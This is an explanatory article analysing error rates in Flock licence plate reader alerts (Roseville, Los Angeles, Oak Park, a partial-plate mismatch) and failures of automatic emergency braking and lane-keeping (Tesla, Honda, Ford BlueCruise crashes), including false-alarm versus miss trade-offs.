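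So we can't tell from the 71 percent alone whether Roseville's cameras were bad or were ordinary cameras in a city with few wanted cars. Emails between the department and Flock suggest the cameras were at least partly to blame. Supervisors complained of "blatant misreads", according to Carscoops' *This California City's AI License Plate Cameras Were Wrong* (2026). Techdirt quotes a reply from a senior product manager at Flock, who said it "pains me to no end that we are missing reads for you". The manager was writing software to detect when a camera had missed a car, so that Flock would not have to "rely on customers to tell us".

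Flock blamed older hardware and high, distant cameras, which could well raise the misread rate. So could photographing only the backs of cars, which the city requested to avoid recording faces. But Jalopnik points out that Flock installs and maintains its own equipment and could have replaced the older cameras. Flock says that performance in Roseville has "significantly improved", but the police department disputes this.

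The department has responded publicly that the 71 percent applies only to automatic alerts, not to officers' own searches, which are the more common use of the system. It says it is still working with its vendor to improve accuracy, and that the cameras have helped to solve cases of attempted homicide and armed robbery. This is a fair defence of keeping the cameras but a weak one of the alerts, since searches use the same readings, and an officer who searches for a plate will not find a car whose plate the camera misread.

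The 416 correct matches may also include stale entries. The department didn't report in its summary whether those cars were still wanted. If some weren't, fewer than 29 percent of the alerts were about a car that police had reason to stop.

### What the vendor's figures measure

Flock has published or given reporters several accuracy figures, and they don't all measure the same thing.

The Institute for Justice reports Flock's claim that its cameras accurately capture 93 of every 100 plates that pass. This figure is closest to *r* in the formula. The cameras may not read some of the other seven plates at all, which produces no text and so no false alert. If three of the seven went unread, *m* would be 4 percent instead of 7, and false alerts would fall by almost half.

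Flock also says that in optimal conditions its cameras read more than 96 percent of licence plate *characters* correctly, according to Business Insider, as quoted by Techdirt. This may be worse than reading 93 percent of plates correctly, because a reading is only useful if every character is right. If each of seven characters has a 96 percent chance of being right and the errors are independent, the camera reads the whole plate correctly only 75 percent of the time (0.96⁷). The true figure would be higher because errors are not independent; mud or glare can spoil several characters at once.

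The highest accuracy claimed is 99 percent. *Auto Journalists Harassed By Cops Just A Result Of Flock Cameras Working* (Hughes, 2026) applies that figure to Flock's 20 billion scans a month and gets 200 million misreads. The Institute for Justice uses 93 percent and gets well over a billion. Both calculations are right if the percentages are shares of whole plates read correctly. But if the 99 percent is a share of characters, it is about the same as 93 percent of seven-character plates, because 0.99⁷ is 0.93. Most misreads match no listed plate and so trigger no alert. If one in 1,000 did match, there would still be roughly 200,000 to 1.4 million false alerts a month across the country.

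Flock Safety (2025) also says that its cameras produced "30% more accurate reads than the competition" in a study by what it calls a neutral law enforcement agency. That description would fit 91 correct reads against a competitor's 70, or 65 against 50.

None of these figures gives the share of alerts that are correct, which is what an officer most needs to know. Flock's 93 percent and Roseville's 71 percent could both be right. A city choosing a system would need a figure measured on its own roads with its own hot lists.

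Before Vallejo, California, bought plate readers, its police ran a randomised trial with New York University researchers so that they would not have to rely on the vendor's claims, according to PoliceOne's *How evidence-based policing helps agencies do better work*. The ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Letter to Berkeley City Council* (2023) cites that trial as evidence that inaccurate reads are "surprisingly common". The trial is now mostly of historical interest, and critics who use it against Flock are citing a test of another company's cameras. Vallejo's readers then were PIPS/Neology devices, and the city announced its partnership with Flock only in September 2020, according to Atlas of Surveillance's *Vallejo Police Department*.

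### When the plate is right and the list is wrong

The formula assumed an accurate hot list. Suppose a share *s* of the listed plates the machine reads correctly should not have been on the list. Correct alerts then fall to *wr*(1 − *s*), while total alerts stay the same. With a third of the entries stale, the 57 percent precision in the first row of the table drops to 38 percent. Even a reader that never misread a plate would have a precision of 1 − *s*, or 67 percent.

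An audit in Los Angeles gives some idea of *s*. In July 2026 the inspector general of the Los Angeles Police Commission published a review of the city's plate readers for August and September 2025, when they made 210,568,103 reads. The review could follow up alerts only from the Axon cameras inside about 1,500 police cars, because the software for the roof-mounted Motorola cameras does not record what officers do about an alert. The Axon cameras sent about 50,180 alerts. Many were duplicates, because several police cars at one scene would read the same plate, and the inspector general counted 5,911 different plates.

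Officers recovered 337 stolen cars. They made 74 arrests in 68 stops and used high-risk tactics in 46 of those stops. In 161 cases, they confirmed that the camera had read the plate correctly, but the car turned out not to be stolen.

The claim that one alert in three was wrong comes from dividing 161 by 161 plus 337, which gives 32.3 percent. The audited alerts came from Axon's cameras, though a summary of a Slashdot story attributes the rate to Flock's. Los Angeles officers use Flock's software to search the Axon data, which may explain the confusion.

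Other denominators give very different answers.

| What the 161 are compared with | Total | Share not stolen |
|---|---|---|
| The 161 and the 337 recovered cars | 498 | 32% |
| Those, plus the 68 arrest stops and 24 recovered stolen plates | 590 | 27% |
| All plates not recorded as "no action taken" | 1,336 | 12% |
| All plates that set off an alert | 5,911 | 2.7% |

The second row assumes that the arrests are separate from the recoveries. The audit describes the recoveries as "without incident" but does not make clear whether they include arrests. The last row covers 4,575 plates for which no action was recorded. Officers either chose that option or chose nothing, in which case the software filled it in. Nobody knows how many of those cars were really stolen, so it would be a mistake to count them all as correct alerts.

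The 32 percent is the most useful of these figures because it covers only cars whose status someone established. It is a fair estimate of *s* if the cars officers followed up resemble the ones they let go, but the two groups may differ. An officer who sees from the record that a theft is two years old might well drive on, leaving the stale entry uncounted among the 4,575.

The inspector general warns that the data are not "a complete or accurate measure" of what officers did. In another 1,182 cases the recorded action did not match what had happened, often because several officers had made entries for the same incident. The four main groups (no action, wrongly recorded, not stolen, recovered) add up to 6,255, which is more than the number of plates, so some plates must be in more than one group. The audit lists misread letters, numbers and states as possible camera errors but gives no count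 of misreads. Los Angeles and Roseville measured different kinds of error, so comparing 32 percent with 71 percent doesn't show which city has the better system.

The audit also does not show that police stopped all 161 cars, although 404 Media and TechSpot both reported that 161 people were pulled over. An officer could have found a car parked, checked the record and left, so 161 is an upper limit on the wrongful stops in this group. Even if police stopped only one in six of these cars, the number of stops would match the Institute for Justice's first national count.

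The police department said such errors generally come from "the timing of record updates outside of the Department's control", such as when another police force is slow to clear a recovered car. This is probably true of many of them, but the audit says only that late updates *may* leave a plate on the list, and it doesn't break the 161 down by cause.

### Oak Park's stops

Oak Park, a suburb of Chicago with eight Flock cameras, counted stops instead of alerts. Each month, its police told a citizens' oversight committee about every stop prompted by an alert. Barnhart (2024), who chaired the committee, adds up the first 21 months on its behalf in *May 2024 Flock Analysis*. The cameras scanned more than five million plates, and police made 37 stops. Of the 32 stops for stolen cars, 15 (47 percent) were mistakes.

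The memo attributes all 15 stops to out-of-date records in the Illinois police database. Oak Park's cameras may still misread plates, but officers presumably compared the plate with the alert before most of these stops, which would have caught the misreads. In any system where officers check the plate carefully, most of the alerts should be misreads, while most of the stops should come from bad records.

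The 47 percent comes from only 32 stops, so its 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from about 31 to 64 percent, and includes the one-in-three figure from Los Angeles. *Zine analyzes Flock ALPR cameras in Oak Park, IL*, an earlier count by the local campaign group Freedom to Thrive Oak Park, put the share of mistaken stops at 40 percent, including officers' own errors. The Institute for Justice looked at the committee's reports over a longer period and found that a third or more of the stops typically ended with police releasing the driver because of data problems. Both groups oppose the cameras, and Barnhart's committee was urging the village to cancel its contract, but the numbers came from the police, who had no reason to exaggerate their mistakes.

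Everyone police stopped by mistake was Black, except possibly one person whose race the committee did not know. Black drivers accounted for 76 percent of stops of all types. The memo doesn't establish why. Anyone could have a stale record, but which drivers are affected depends on where the cameras are, whose cars get stolen and which alerts officers choose to act on.

The police did not act on most of the alerts. Their figures for early 2024 list alerts for 140 stolen cars, 15 felony vehicles and 13 missing people, yet the department reported no stops from January to April. It blamed a shortage of officers.

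### The missing numbers

Nobody appears to publish a misread rate for ordinary traffic that someone other than the vendor has measured. A clerk could easily produce one by reading the plates in 2,500 randomly chosen photographs and comparing them with the machine's text. If the misread rate were 7 percent, that sample would measure it to within about one percentage point. Flock and its customers have the photographs until they delete them, which in Oak Park happened after 30 days, according to *Usage of Automatic License Plate Readers (ALPR)*, a memo by the village's police chief (Johnson, 2025).

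False negatives are harder to count, because a missed car leaves no alert to check. Roseville's police noticed some only when they already knew a suspect's car had passed a camera. A department could count misses by putting a few of its own cars on the hot list and driving them past its cameras, but none of the places described here reported doing so.

No city has published separate counts of misreads and stale entries at every step from reads to alerts to stops. Roseville counted misreads among its alerts, Los Angeles counted cars that turned out not to be stolen, and Oak Park counted mistaken stops. The Los Angeles inspector general has recommended a standard way of recording every stop that begins with an alert. Oak Park, which had disclosed its errors in regular reports, ended its Flock contract on August 5, 2025, according to a later update to Village of Oak Park's *Automated License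 Plate Readers* (2022).

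## When do emergency braking and lane-keeping fail?

Carmakers don't publish how often their cars brake when nothing is in the way, so the main evidence on this "phantom braking" is drivers' complaints. The largest collection of complaints is about Tesla.

### Phantom braking in Teslas

In February 2022, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, began investigating about 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. Owners had reported that their cars slowed suddenly at highway speed with nothing ahead. The agency closed the case on June 29, 2026. NHTSA's closing document, *ODI Resume* (2026), records 1,182 complaints to the agency and 25,731 reports from Tesla. Without duplicates, there are about 25,900, or one for every 27 cars. They probably come from far fewer than 25,900 cars, because the document also gives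 3,547 as the number of unique vehicle numbers.

In a typical complaint, the car lost 10 to 20 mph in one to three seconds. That ranges from ordinary slowing (10 mph in three seconds) to about as hard as a car can brake (20 mph in one second). Many drivers described being on fast roads in sunny weather, with shadows on the surface. They usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars did not stop completely or leave their lane.

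NHTSA identified no crashes, perhaps because the braking is dangerous mainly when someone is tailgating. If a Tesla slows by 20 mph (about 9 metres per second) and the driver behind brakes in the same way 1.5 seconds later, the gap between them shrinks by 9 × 1.5, or about 13 metres. At 70 mph, a driver who keeps a two-second distance is more than 60 metres behind, but a driver only 10 metres behind would hit the Tesla. The agency concluded that the demonstrated hazard was low.

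The cause is less clear. In mid-2021, Tesla stopped using radar in these cars and relied on cameras alone, and the trend in complaints began that November. NHTSA says only that Tesla's data showed "some behavior that aligned with" the change. The shadows fit the idea that removing radar caused the braking. A shadow can look like an object to a camera but reflects no radio waves, so radar could have shown that nothing was there. But cars with radar, such as Honda's, also brake when nothing is in the way.

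Complaints have almost stopped. NHTSA counted 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. Tesla released software updates aimed at the problem in February and March 2022, which may explain part of the decline. But NHTSA had only 314 complaints when it opened the investigation, so roughly 800 more must have arrived between then and the end of 2023, mostly after those updates. The agency noticed that complaints rose around public events such as a recall and the opening of the investigation, so complaint counts partly measure publicity. Owners may also have grown used to the braking or sold their cars.

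The investigation covered braking by cruise control, including when it runs as part of Autopilot or Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more ambitious Level 2 system. It did not cover automatic emergency braking, which stays on in the background and sounds a warning when it acts. NHTSA states that closing the case does not mean it found the cars free of safety defects.

### Emergency braking with nothing ahead

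Emergency braking produces false positives too, and these can be more dangerous because the braking is harder. In January 2025, NHTSA upgraded an investigation of false braking in about 295,000 Honda Insight and Passport vehicles to an engineering analysis, the last stage before it can seek a recall. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) counts 475 vehicles with reports that may relate to the problem, or about one in 620. Three reports allege that the braking caused a crash. The document's table lists three incidents with eight people hurt, but its text mentions only two reports that allege injury.

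Honda told the agency that some customers possibly had "an inadequate understanding" of the system and its limitations. Many owners complained that dealers could not reproduce the braking or had told them it was normal. The dealers may sometimes have been right that it was normal. For example, when the car ahead slows to turn off the road, a driver can tell that it will be gone in time, but software that extrapolates the car's current path may predict a collision and brake. The sensors have detected a real car and the prediction is reasonable given what the software can measure, but to the driver the braking seems unnecessary.

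A separate Honda investigation is ten times larger. According to AP News' *US probe of Hondas that can activate emergency braking for no reason* (2024), it covered nearly 3 million vehicles and had drawn 1,294 complaints by April 2024, when NHTSA upgraded it too. That is about one complaint for every 2,300 vehicles, well below the rate for the Insight and Passport, though the difference may have more to do with which owners file complaints than with how the brakes perform.

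NHTSA opened another engineering analysis, EA25006, on October 23, 2025, into "Automatic Emergency Braking Errors", which could mean needless braking, missed obstacles or both. NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2025) lists 32 complaints by number but names no manufacturer or model, so on its own it shows little more than that the agency took the complaints seriously enough to open an engineering analysis.

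### Why stopped cars are hard to detect

A braking system can have trouble detecting a car stopped in the middle of a motorway lane, because the roadside is full of other large, solid objects that don't move.

Radar is good at measuring how fast an object is approaching. It can pick out a slower lorry ahead because the lorry's speed differs from that of the road and everything fixed to it. But a stopped car approaches at the same speed as a bridge, a sign or a crash barrier. To tell them apart, the radar has to locate the object precisely, and it is much worse at that. If a radar measures direction to within two degrees either way, it could misplace an object 100 metres away by about 3.5 metres to either side, almost the width of an American motorway lane. The object could be a car in the lane or a sign beside it. Uncertainty about height makes it similarly hard to tell a stopped car from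 an overhead sign or bridge.

Engineers have often dealt with this by making the software ignore some or all radar reflections from stationary objects. But if the software has already tracked a car as moving, it can keep tracking that car after it stops. This is why a car can handle a traffic jam smoothly for an hour and then drive into a vehicle that was already stationary when it came into range.

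A camera can help by recognising the object as a car, but it has to do so early. If a camera has 1,280 pixels across a 50-degree view, a car 1.8 metres wide and 100 metres away fills about 26 of them. If the gap is closing at 30 metres per second (67 mph), the time to collision is 3.3 seconds. Software can estimate this time by dividing the width of the car's image by the rate at which it grows. But at 30 images a second, the car's image grows by only about a quarter of a pixel from one image to the next. The software needs several images to measure that growth reliably, which leaves less time to brake.

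Darkness makes a vehicle's outline harder to find, and glare can hide it completely. The recognition software may also have had little relevant training, because most motorway cars in its training images are moving with the traffic and seen squarely from behind. Images of cars stopped in a live lane are rare, and images of overturned lorries or cars standing sideways are rarer still. Developers can collect more of these examples, but they cannot anticipate every arrangement.

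### Two Fords at night

Two fatal crashes in early 2024 involved both the radar problem and the camera problem. In each, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system, hit a stationary car. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates major transport accidents, published its findings in March 2026. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes in unusual detail what the software was designed to ignore.

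In San Antonio, Texas, at 9:48 p.m. on February 24, a Mach-E was travelling at 74.7 mph in the centre lane of Interstate 10. The car ahead of it changed lanes quickly to avoid a stationary Honda CR-V. The Ford did not, and the Honda's driver died. The Honda's taillights and hazard lights were probably on. Eight days later, in Philadelphia, another Mach-E was doing 72.4 mph at 3:16 a.m. in a roadworks zone with a 45 mph limit. Again the car ahead swerved around an obstacle, this time a stopped Hyundai Elantra and a Toyota Prius. The Ford hit the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius, killing both drivers. Neither Ford recorded any braking or steering before impact, by the system or by the driver. (Both drivers were distracted, and the one in Philadelphia was also impaired by alcohol.)

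Adaptive cruise control was one of BlueCruise's two ways to slow the car, but Ford designed it not to slow for detected stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph. A vehicle counts as stationary if the sensors have never registered it as moving. Ford told investigators it was worried about false alarms from signs, overpasses and bridge abutments, and about the effect of sudden phantom braking on surrounding traffic. Both Fords were travelling above 65 mph, so cruise control would not have slowed for the stopped cars even if the sensors had recognised them perfectly. The owner's manual doesn't specifically mention this limit.

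That left automatic emergency braking, which has no such cut-off. According to the manual, it can detect stationary vehicles up to the car's top speed. But it needs high confidence from the camera and radar together before it acts, and Ford said it would not expect current systems to reach that confidence for a stationary car at high speed in the dark.

Data recorded by the Philadelphia car show that its camera never detected a threat. The combined camera and radar system detected the stationary Elantra 0.4 seconds before impact, most likely from the radar signal alone, but its confidence was below the threshold for requesting braking. In the last 0.2 seconds the system requested a collision warning, which has a lower threshold, but nobody knows whether the driver received it.

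At 72 mph, the Ford would have had to start braking hard about two seconds before the collision to avoid it. Braking fully from 0.4 seconds out would have reduced the impact speed by only about 7 mph. So lowering the confidence threshold would not have saved anyone unless it had also let the system act on weaker evidence much earlier. The car that swerved had hidden the Elantra until shortly before the crash, which limited how early the system could get that evidence.

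Speed made the problem harder. At the posted 45 mph, the stopping time would have been 1.3 seconds, and Ford's restriction on cruise control would not have applied. The NTSB concluded that the warning and braking systems would have been more likely to help at that speed. But even late braking can save lives. In one of the board's calculations, a car travelling at 74 mph that begins braking hard 146 feet from a stopped vehicle hits it at about 39 mph. The board cites research that puts the risk of serious or fatal injury at about 76 percent in a crash at 74 mph and below 1 percent at 39 mph.

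### Darkness, glare and fog

Other automatic braking systems, like Ford's, struggle at night and at high speed. When NHTSA proposed delaying a stricter braking standard by two years in November 2026, it said 2025 models had trouble "consistently avoiding contact" at high speed and in low light in preliminary tests. The agency's administrator said the technology had not progressed as much as expected, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*.

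Glare and fog are a particular problem for cars that rely on cameras alone. NHTSA opened an investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving in October 2024 after four crashes in which the cars had entered areas of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. The agency upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis in 2026. Radar would still work in fog or dust, though as the Fords showed, a radar signal is of limited use if the software disregards it. A camera-only car has to detect that its camera has stopped working properly. This is difficult because an image washed out by low sun may show no car, just like an image of an empty road.

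Clothing can also matter. AAA (2025), the American motoring organisation, drove 2024 and 2025 models at 25 mph towards a dummy that crossed their path, by day and by night. The dummy wore either ordinary clothes or the high-visibility clothing that road workers wear. AASHTO Journal's *AAA* quotes Greg Brannon, who directs AAA's automotive engineering research, as calling the recent improvements in pedestrian braking promising but the performance with high-visibility clothing "mixed". Reflective strips help human drivers notice a person at night, but software trained mostly on people in ordinary clothes may not recognise the bright bands as a person.

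### Cars that cross or turn

Braking systems also fail with crossing traffic when the front camera's view is too narrow. Suppose two cars are about to collide at a junction, approaching at right angles and both travelling at 30 mph. Until they meet, each car sees the other 45 degrees to the side of straight ahead. A front camera with a 50-degree view covers only 25 degrees to either side, so the other car is outside the picture almost until impact. A wider camera or extra radars at the corners of the car can fix this, but the software then has to predict two paths instead of one.

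AAA's *Braking Bad Automatic Emergency Braking Absent When You Need It Most* (2022) reports that the test cars avoided 17 of 20 collisions with a stationary car at 30 mph, but only 6 of 20 at 40 mph. They avoided none of the collisions in the junction tests, where another car crossed at right angles or the test car turned left in front of oncoming traffic. From 2016 to 2020, those two situations accounted for 39.2 percent of deaths in the crashes between two passenger vehicles that AAA considered.

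Automatic braking for a car straight ahead has improved a great deal. AAA's *Safety Progress in New AEB Technology* (2024) reports that 2024 models avoided every forward collision in tests at up to 35 mph, while 2017 and 2018 models avoided 51 percent. But none avoided a collision at 55 mph, according to CollisionWeek's *AAA Research Shows 100% of 2024 Model Vehicles with AEB Avoided Forwards* (2024). Stopping from 55 mph takes about two and a half times the distance needed at 35 mph.

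Emergency braking at intersections has also improved somewhat. AAA tested four 2026 models with systems designed for intersections. All four avoided a crash in the standardised left-turn test, but three hit an oncoming vehicle that turned into their path, according to Automotive Fleet's *AAA Testing Finds Gaps in Intersection AEB Crash Prevention* (2026). Four cars are too few to show how common this weakness is across the market.

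The result makes sense if the standard test resembled the one from 2022, in which the test car made the turn. A car can detect early that it is about to cross another lane because it measures its own steering. An oncoming car looks like ordinary traffic until it begins to turn, and a system that braked for every car that might turn would brake at nearly every junction.

### When the lane lines mislead

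Lane-centring fails differently because it mainly tracks painted lines. If the lines are worn or covered, or if they split, the software may follow something that is not a lane.

That happened in Mountain View, California, on March 23, 2018. Walter Huang, an Apple engineer, was driving a Tesla Model X south on US Highway 101 with Autopilot on. He was approaching an exit that leaves the highway on the left. A paved triangle, bounded by painted lines and ending at a concrete barrier, separates the exit from the main road. The NTSB's June 2018 preliminary report gave the following timeline.

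| Time before impact | What the car was doing |
|---|---|
| 8 seconds | Following another car at about 65 mph, with cruise control set to 75 |
| 7 seconds | Beginning to steer left, still behind the other car |
| 6 seconds | No longer detecting Huang's hands on the wheel |
| 4 seconds | No longer following a car |
| 3 seconds | Starting to speed up from 62 mph |
| 0 seconds | Hitting the end of the barrier at 70.8 mph |

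The car did not brake or try to steer away. Its steering and cruise control were each doing roughly what they normally do. As the car moved left, it entered the triangle, where the lines on either side look much like the edges of a lane, and the steering kept it between them. The vehicle it had been following was no longer ahead, so cruise control accelerated towards the 75 mph Huang had chosen.

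The car covered nearly 90 metres in the last three seconds before impact, and hard braking from 62 mph takes about 50 metres, so there was still time to stop. But the collision warning gave no alert and the emergency braking did not activate. Braking systems of the time tended to ignore fixed roadside objects like the barrier.

The NTSB's final report, in 2020, attributed the steering error to limitations of Autopilot and said Huang didn't respond because he was distracted, probably by a game on his phone. It also found that the impact was worse because the metal cushion on the end of the barrier had been crushed in an earlier collision and not yet repaired. Huang had complained that his car veered towards the barrier at that spot, and data from an earlier trip confirmed that the car had done so and that he had corrected it. The fault was therefore repeatable, like the misread plate in Roseville,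 and Huang had to correct the steering every time it happened.

Newer systems still make mistakes about lanes. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation of about 2.9 million Teslas after 58 reports of traffic violations with Full Self-Driving in use. In some of these, the cars crossed double yellow lines or entered oncoming lanes. Besides keeping to a lane, Full Self-Driving also chooses lanes and makes turns, so it has more ways to end up in the wrong one than Huang's car did.

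### How many crashes emergency braking prevents

Despite these failures, emergency braking prevents many crashes. The best estimates come from PARTS, a partnership in which carmakers share vehicle data with NHTSA. Its January 2025 study covered 98 million vehicles and 21 million police-reported crashes. It found that cars with emergency braking rear-ended other vehicles about 49 percent less often than cars without it. The reduction grew from 46 percent in 2015–2017 models to 52 percent in 2021–2023 models. The reduction in crashes with pedestrians and cyclists was only 9 percent.

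PARTS estimated the effect of emergency braking by comparing how often cars hit the one in front with how often they were hit from behind. Crashes per car would be a misleading measure, because cars with emergency braking are newer and may have different drivers or cover different distances. The braking should reduce the first kind of crash but hardly affect the second, so the second indicates how much the cars are exposed to traffic. For example, if cars without the feature hit the car in front 1,000 times and are hit from behind 1,000 times, while cars with it have 510 and 1,000 such crashes, the ratio falls from 1 to 0.51, a reduction of 49 percent. The study also adjusted for differences such as the driver's age.

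Phantom braking slightly distorts this method's estimate. If needless stops caused 50 extra crashes from behind in the second group, the ratio would be 510 to 1,050, and the estimated benefit would rise to 51 percent even though the systems had caused those extra crashes. The distortion is small unless phantom braking causes many crashes, and nothing in the complaints suggests that it does. But the 49 percent estimate covers only crashes into the car in front, so it should not be read as the net effect of all the braking these systems do.

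Older research reached a similar figure by other means. AAA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Performance in the Context of Common Crash Scenarios* (2022) cites estimates of 50 percent fewer rear-end crashes with emergency braking, and 11 percent fewer relevant crashes with a system that only warns drivers when they drift out of their lane. Track tests of individual cars can't provide these estimates, because real crashes happen at all speeds and many drivers have already begun to brake.

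There is much less evidence that Level 2 systems, which combine steering and cruise control, make driving safer. According to the NTSB, a 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, compared Nissan and BMW models that had Level 2 systems with the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance features such as emergency braking. The Level 2 cars did not crash less often, and the institute concluded that these systems are mainly a convenience. The cars were from 2013 to 2019, so newer systems could do better, but their makers have not yet shown this with an equally good comparison.

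Emergency braking is now close to universal in new American cars. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that 20 manufacturers have fitted it to nearly all the vehicles they sell in the United States that weigh up to 10,000 pounds, including large pickups and vans. But it doesn't always work well. Two months earlier, the institute tested front-crash prevention in cargo vans and heavy-duty pickups and gave many of them "marginal" or "poor" ratings, according to Claims Journal's *Cargo Vans, Work Pickups Struggled in IIHS Crash Avoidance Tests* (2026). These vehicles need the help because their weight makes them do more damage to whatever they hit.

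### Trading false alarms for misses

Ford accepted that at high speed its system might miss a stationary car, so that it would not brake for bridges. Engineers make this choice because cars meet bridges far more often than stopped cars in their path, though it looks terrible after the San Antonio crash.

Suppose that over many years of motorway driving, a car's radar detects 100,000 stationary objects, and only one is a stopped vehicle in its path that the driver has failed to notice. If the software wrongly judges one harmless object in 1,000 to be in the way, the car will brake unnecessarily about 100 times for each crash it could prevent. For half of the car's emergency stops to be correct, the software could misjudge only one harmless object in 100,000. Plate readers have the same problem because wanted cars are rare.

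Half might be more than anyone needs. Let *F* be the harm done by a needless stop and *M* the extra harm done by a crash the car could have prevented. If *p* is the probability that the obstacle is real, braking is worthwhile when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which means when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a preventable crash is 200 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should brake whenever the probability of such a crash is above about half a percent. Just above that threshold, nearly all stops would be needless, but braking would still do less harm on average than not braking.

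A driver whose car brakes hard for shadows every week will turn the feature off if possible, and it will then miss every real hazard. The Mach-E, for example, lets drivers disable emergency braking until they next start the car. *F* also includes harm to anyone following, though this harm may be shrinking. IIHS's *Autobrake slashes rear-end crash risk associated with red light safety cameras* (2025) found that emergency braking helps prevent the rear-end crashes that occur when drivers stop short at junctions with red light cameras. Emergency braking in the following car should offer some of the same protection when the car ahead stops short for no reason.

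Ford's features use different thresholds for different actions. A false warning is only annoying, so the collision warning requires less certainty than braking does. Grading the response this way reduces the harm caused by uncertainty, provided the driver can act on a warning, but in Philadelphia the warning came too late to help anyone.

Carmakers also have to decide what to do when two sensors disagree. Suppose a radar and a camera make independent errors, and each misses 10 percent of real obstacles and wrongly reports one harmless object in 1,000.

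| When the car brakes | Real obstacles missed | Harmless objects it brakes for |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor, used alone | 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Either sensor reports an obstacle | 1% | About 2 in 1,000 |
| Both sensors report an obstacle | 19% | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Requiring both sensors to agree nearly eliminates false alarms but produces almost twice as many misses as a single sensor. Ford's system is more complex than the rule in the table's bottom row, but it behaved similarly in Philadelphia, where a radar signal was not enough without support from the camera. As with a second plate camera, a second sensor helps less than the table implies, because a stopped car at night is difficult for both sensors.

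Better sensors and software can reduce both kinds of error at once, and the improvement in AAA's tests between the 2017 and 2024 models may be an example. The published results can't confirm this because they count only avoided collisions, so a car that often braked needlessly could also have scored 100 percent. NHTSA's complaint files count needless stops but not the crashes that the same settings prevented. A regulator would need both numbers for the same car to judge whether the carmaker has chosen a sensible threshold. In its November 2026 proposal, NHTSA asked the public and industry for data on false-positive braking and the risks of unexpected stops.

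## Were these systems pursuing the wrong objective?

In 2026, somebody at a photo shoot in Los Angeles lost a New Jersey licence plate, 34 03 DTM, from a Jaguar Land Rover test car. The company reported the loss to the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department. Police list lost plates as stolen because anyone who finds one could put it on another car, so this plate went into the FBI's national database as stolen. But the entry left out the 03 and read 34 DTM.

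On a Sunday in late June, four police cars boxed in a Range Rover outside a shop in Plymouth, Minnesota. Flock's cameras had flagged its plate, 34 10 DTM. The driver was Joel Feder, a motoring journalist who had borrowed the car to review it. Feder recalls in *How Flock Cameras Wrongly Tracked Me for Days Over ‘Stolen’ Plates* that the officers had their hands on their guns.

In July, police in Nebraska stopped a second journalist, Tim Esterdahl, in a Range Rover with the plate 34 08 DTM. Esterdahl (2026) explains in *Flock Camera AI Screw-Up Led to My 90-Minute Police Traffic Stop* that the stop took so long because the officer could not find the car's identification number in the police database, where unsold test cars often don't appear. A replacement plate had reached the regional fleet office the day before, but nobody had fitted it yet.

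### What the software looked for

Feder first assumed that the camera had missed the 10, because New Jersey prints the middle digits of these plates at about half the normal size. Joshua Thomas, Flock's chief communications officer, told him instead that the software had searched for the characters 34 DTM and found them. "It just didn't say if there's more here, then don't do it," he said, in remarks Schneier quotes. Thomas added that a full-sized 10 would have made no difference, because police want an alert if "any of the characters" on the hot list turn up.

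That rule, taken literally, would produce an alert for almost every passing car. The real rule probably requires all the listed characters to appear in the right order but allows others in between. Flock could settle whether its software read the 10 by publishing the text the camera recorded, but if Thomas is right, the alert would have gone out either way.

The first of three separate faults was in the data entry. It isn't certain who dropped the digits, since the Plymouth police report records only that the plate "was reported as" 34DTM. Jaguar Land Rover told journalists that it had reported one specific plate, which suggests that the sheriff's department dropped them.

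The second fault was the matching rule, and the mistake in the entry did harm only in combination with it.

| Entry | Matching rule | Alert for the two Range Rovers? | Alert for the lost plate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 DTM | Extra characters allowed (what happened) | Yes | Yes |
| 34 03 DTM | Extra characters allowed | No | Yes |
| 34 DTM | Exact match only | No | No |

With exact matching, the incorrect entry would have matched neither Range Rover. Police would have missed the lost plate, but they would not have boxed in a journalist.

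The Drive's *I Reported on Flock’s Cameras. Now I’m One of the System’s Mistakes*, a podcast with Feder, argues that the FBI's database should have rejected an incomplete plate, as a tax website rejects an incomplete Social Security number. An incomplete plate is harder to detect because Social Security numbers all have nine digits, while American plates come in more than 8,000 formats, according to Plymouth's police chief, Eric Fadden. A database that doesn't include every format can't detect that 34 DTM is only part of a plate.

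The third fault was the preference behind the rule, which was to catch more wanted cars even if that meant more false alarms. Partial matching has good uses. One reader of Schneier's blog described seeing a pickup weaving across a motorway in Utah about 30 years ago and phoning in its make and part of its plate. Police soon stopped the driver. But those officers knew they had only part of a plate, and they were looking for one make of vehicle on one road. The officers in Plymouth had an entry that looked complete, from a nationwide list.

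Fadden defended his officers and Flock. He said that if he had pulled up behind the car himself, he could have missed the small digits, typed in 34 DTM and made the same stop. That's plausible, but an officer would have had to happen to be behind the car and decide to check its plate. Feder said an officer told him that police were tracking four other cars with 34 DTM plates around Minnesota that same week.

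### How sure is sure enough?

How many false alarms are worth accepting depends on what each kind of mistake costs. The rule that tells a car when to brake works for police alerts too. Let *C*<sub>fp</sub> be the harm done by acting on a false alert, *C*<sub>fn</sub> the harm done by ignoring a true one, and *p* the probability that the alert is true. Acting is worthwhile when

*p* > *C*<sub>fp</sub> / (*C*<sub>fp</sub> + *C*<sub>fn</sub>)

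Suppose a wrongful stop does 10 units of harm and a stolen car that gets away does 5. The threshold is then 10/(10 + 5), or two-thirds, so police should act only on alerts that are at least that likely to be right.

Suppose the police department counts only 0.5 of those 10 units, for its officers' time, because the driver bears the rest. Its threshold falls to 0.5/5.5, or 9 percent, so officers now stop a car even when the alert has only a 20 percent chance of being right. On average that stop does 8 units of harm (0.8 × 10), while letting the car go would do 1 unit (0.2 × 5). But the department counts only 0.4 of those 8 units, so the stop looks better to it than letting the car go. Economists call harm that falls on outsiders an externality.

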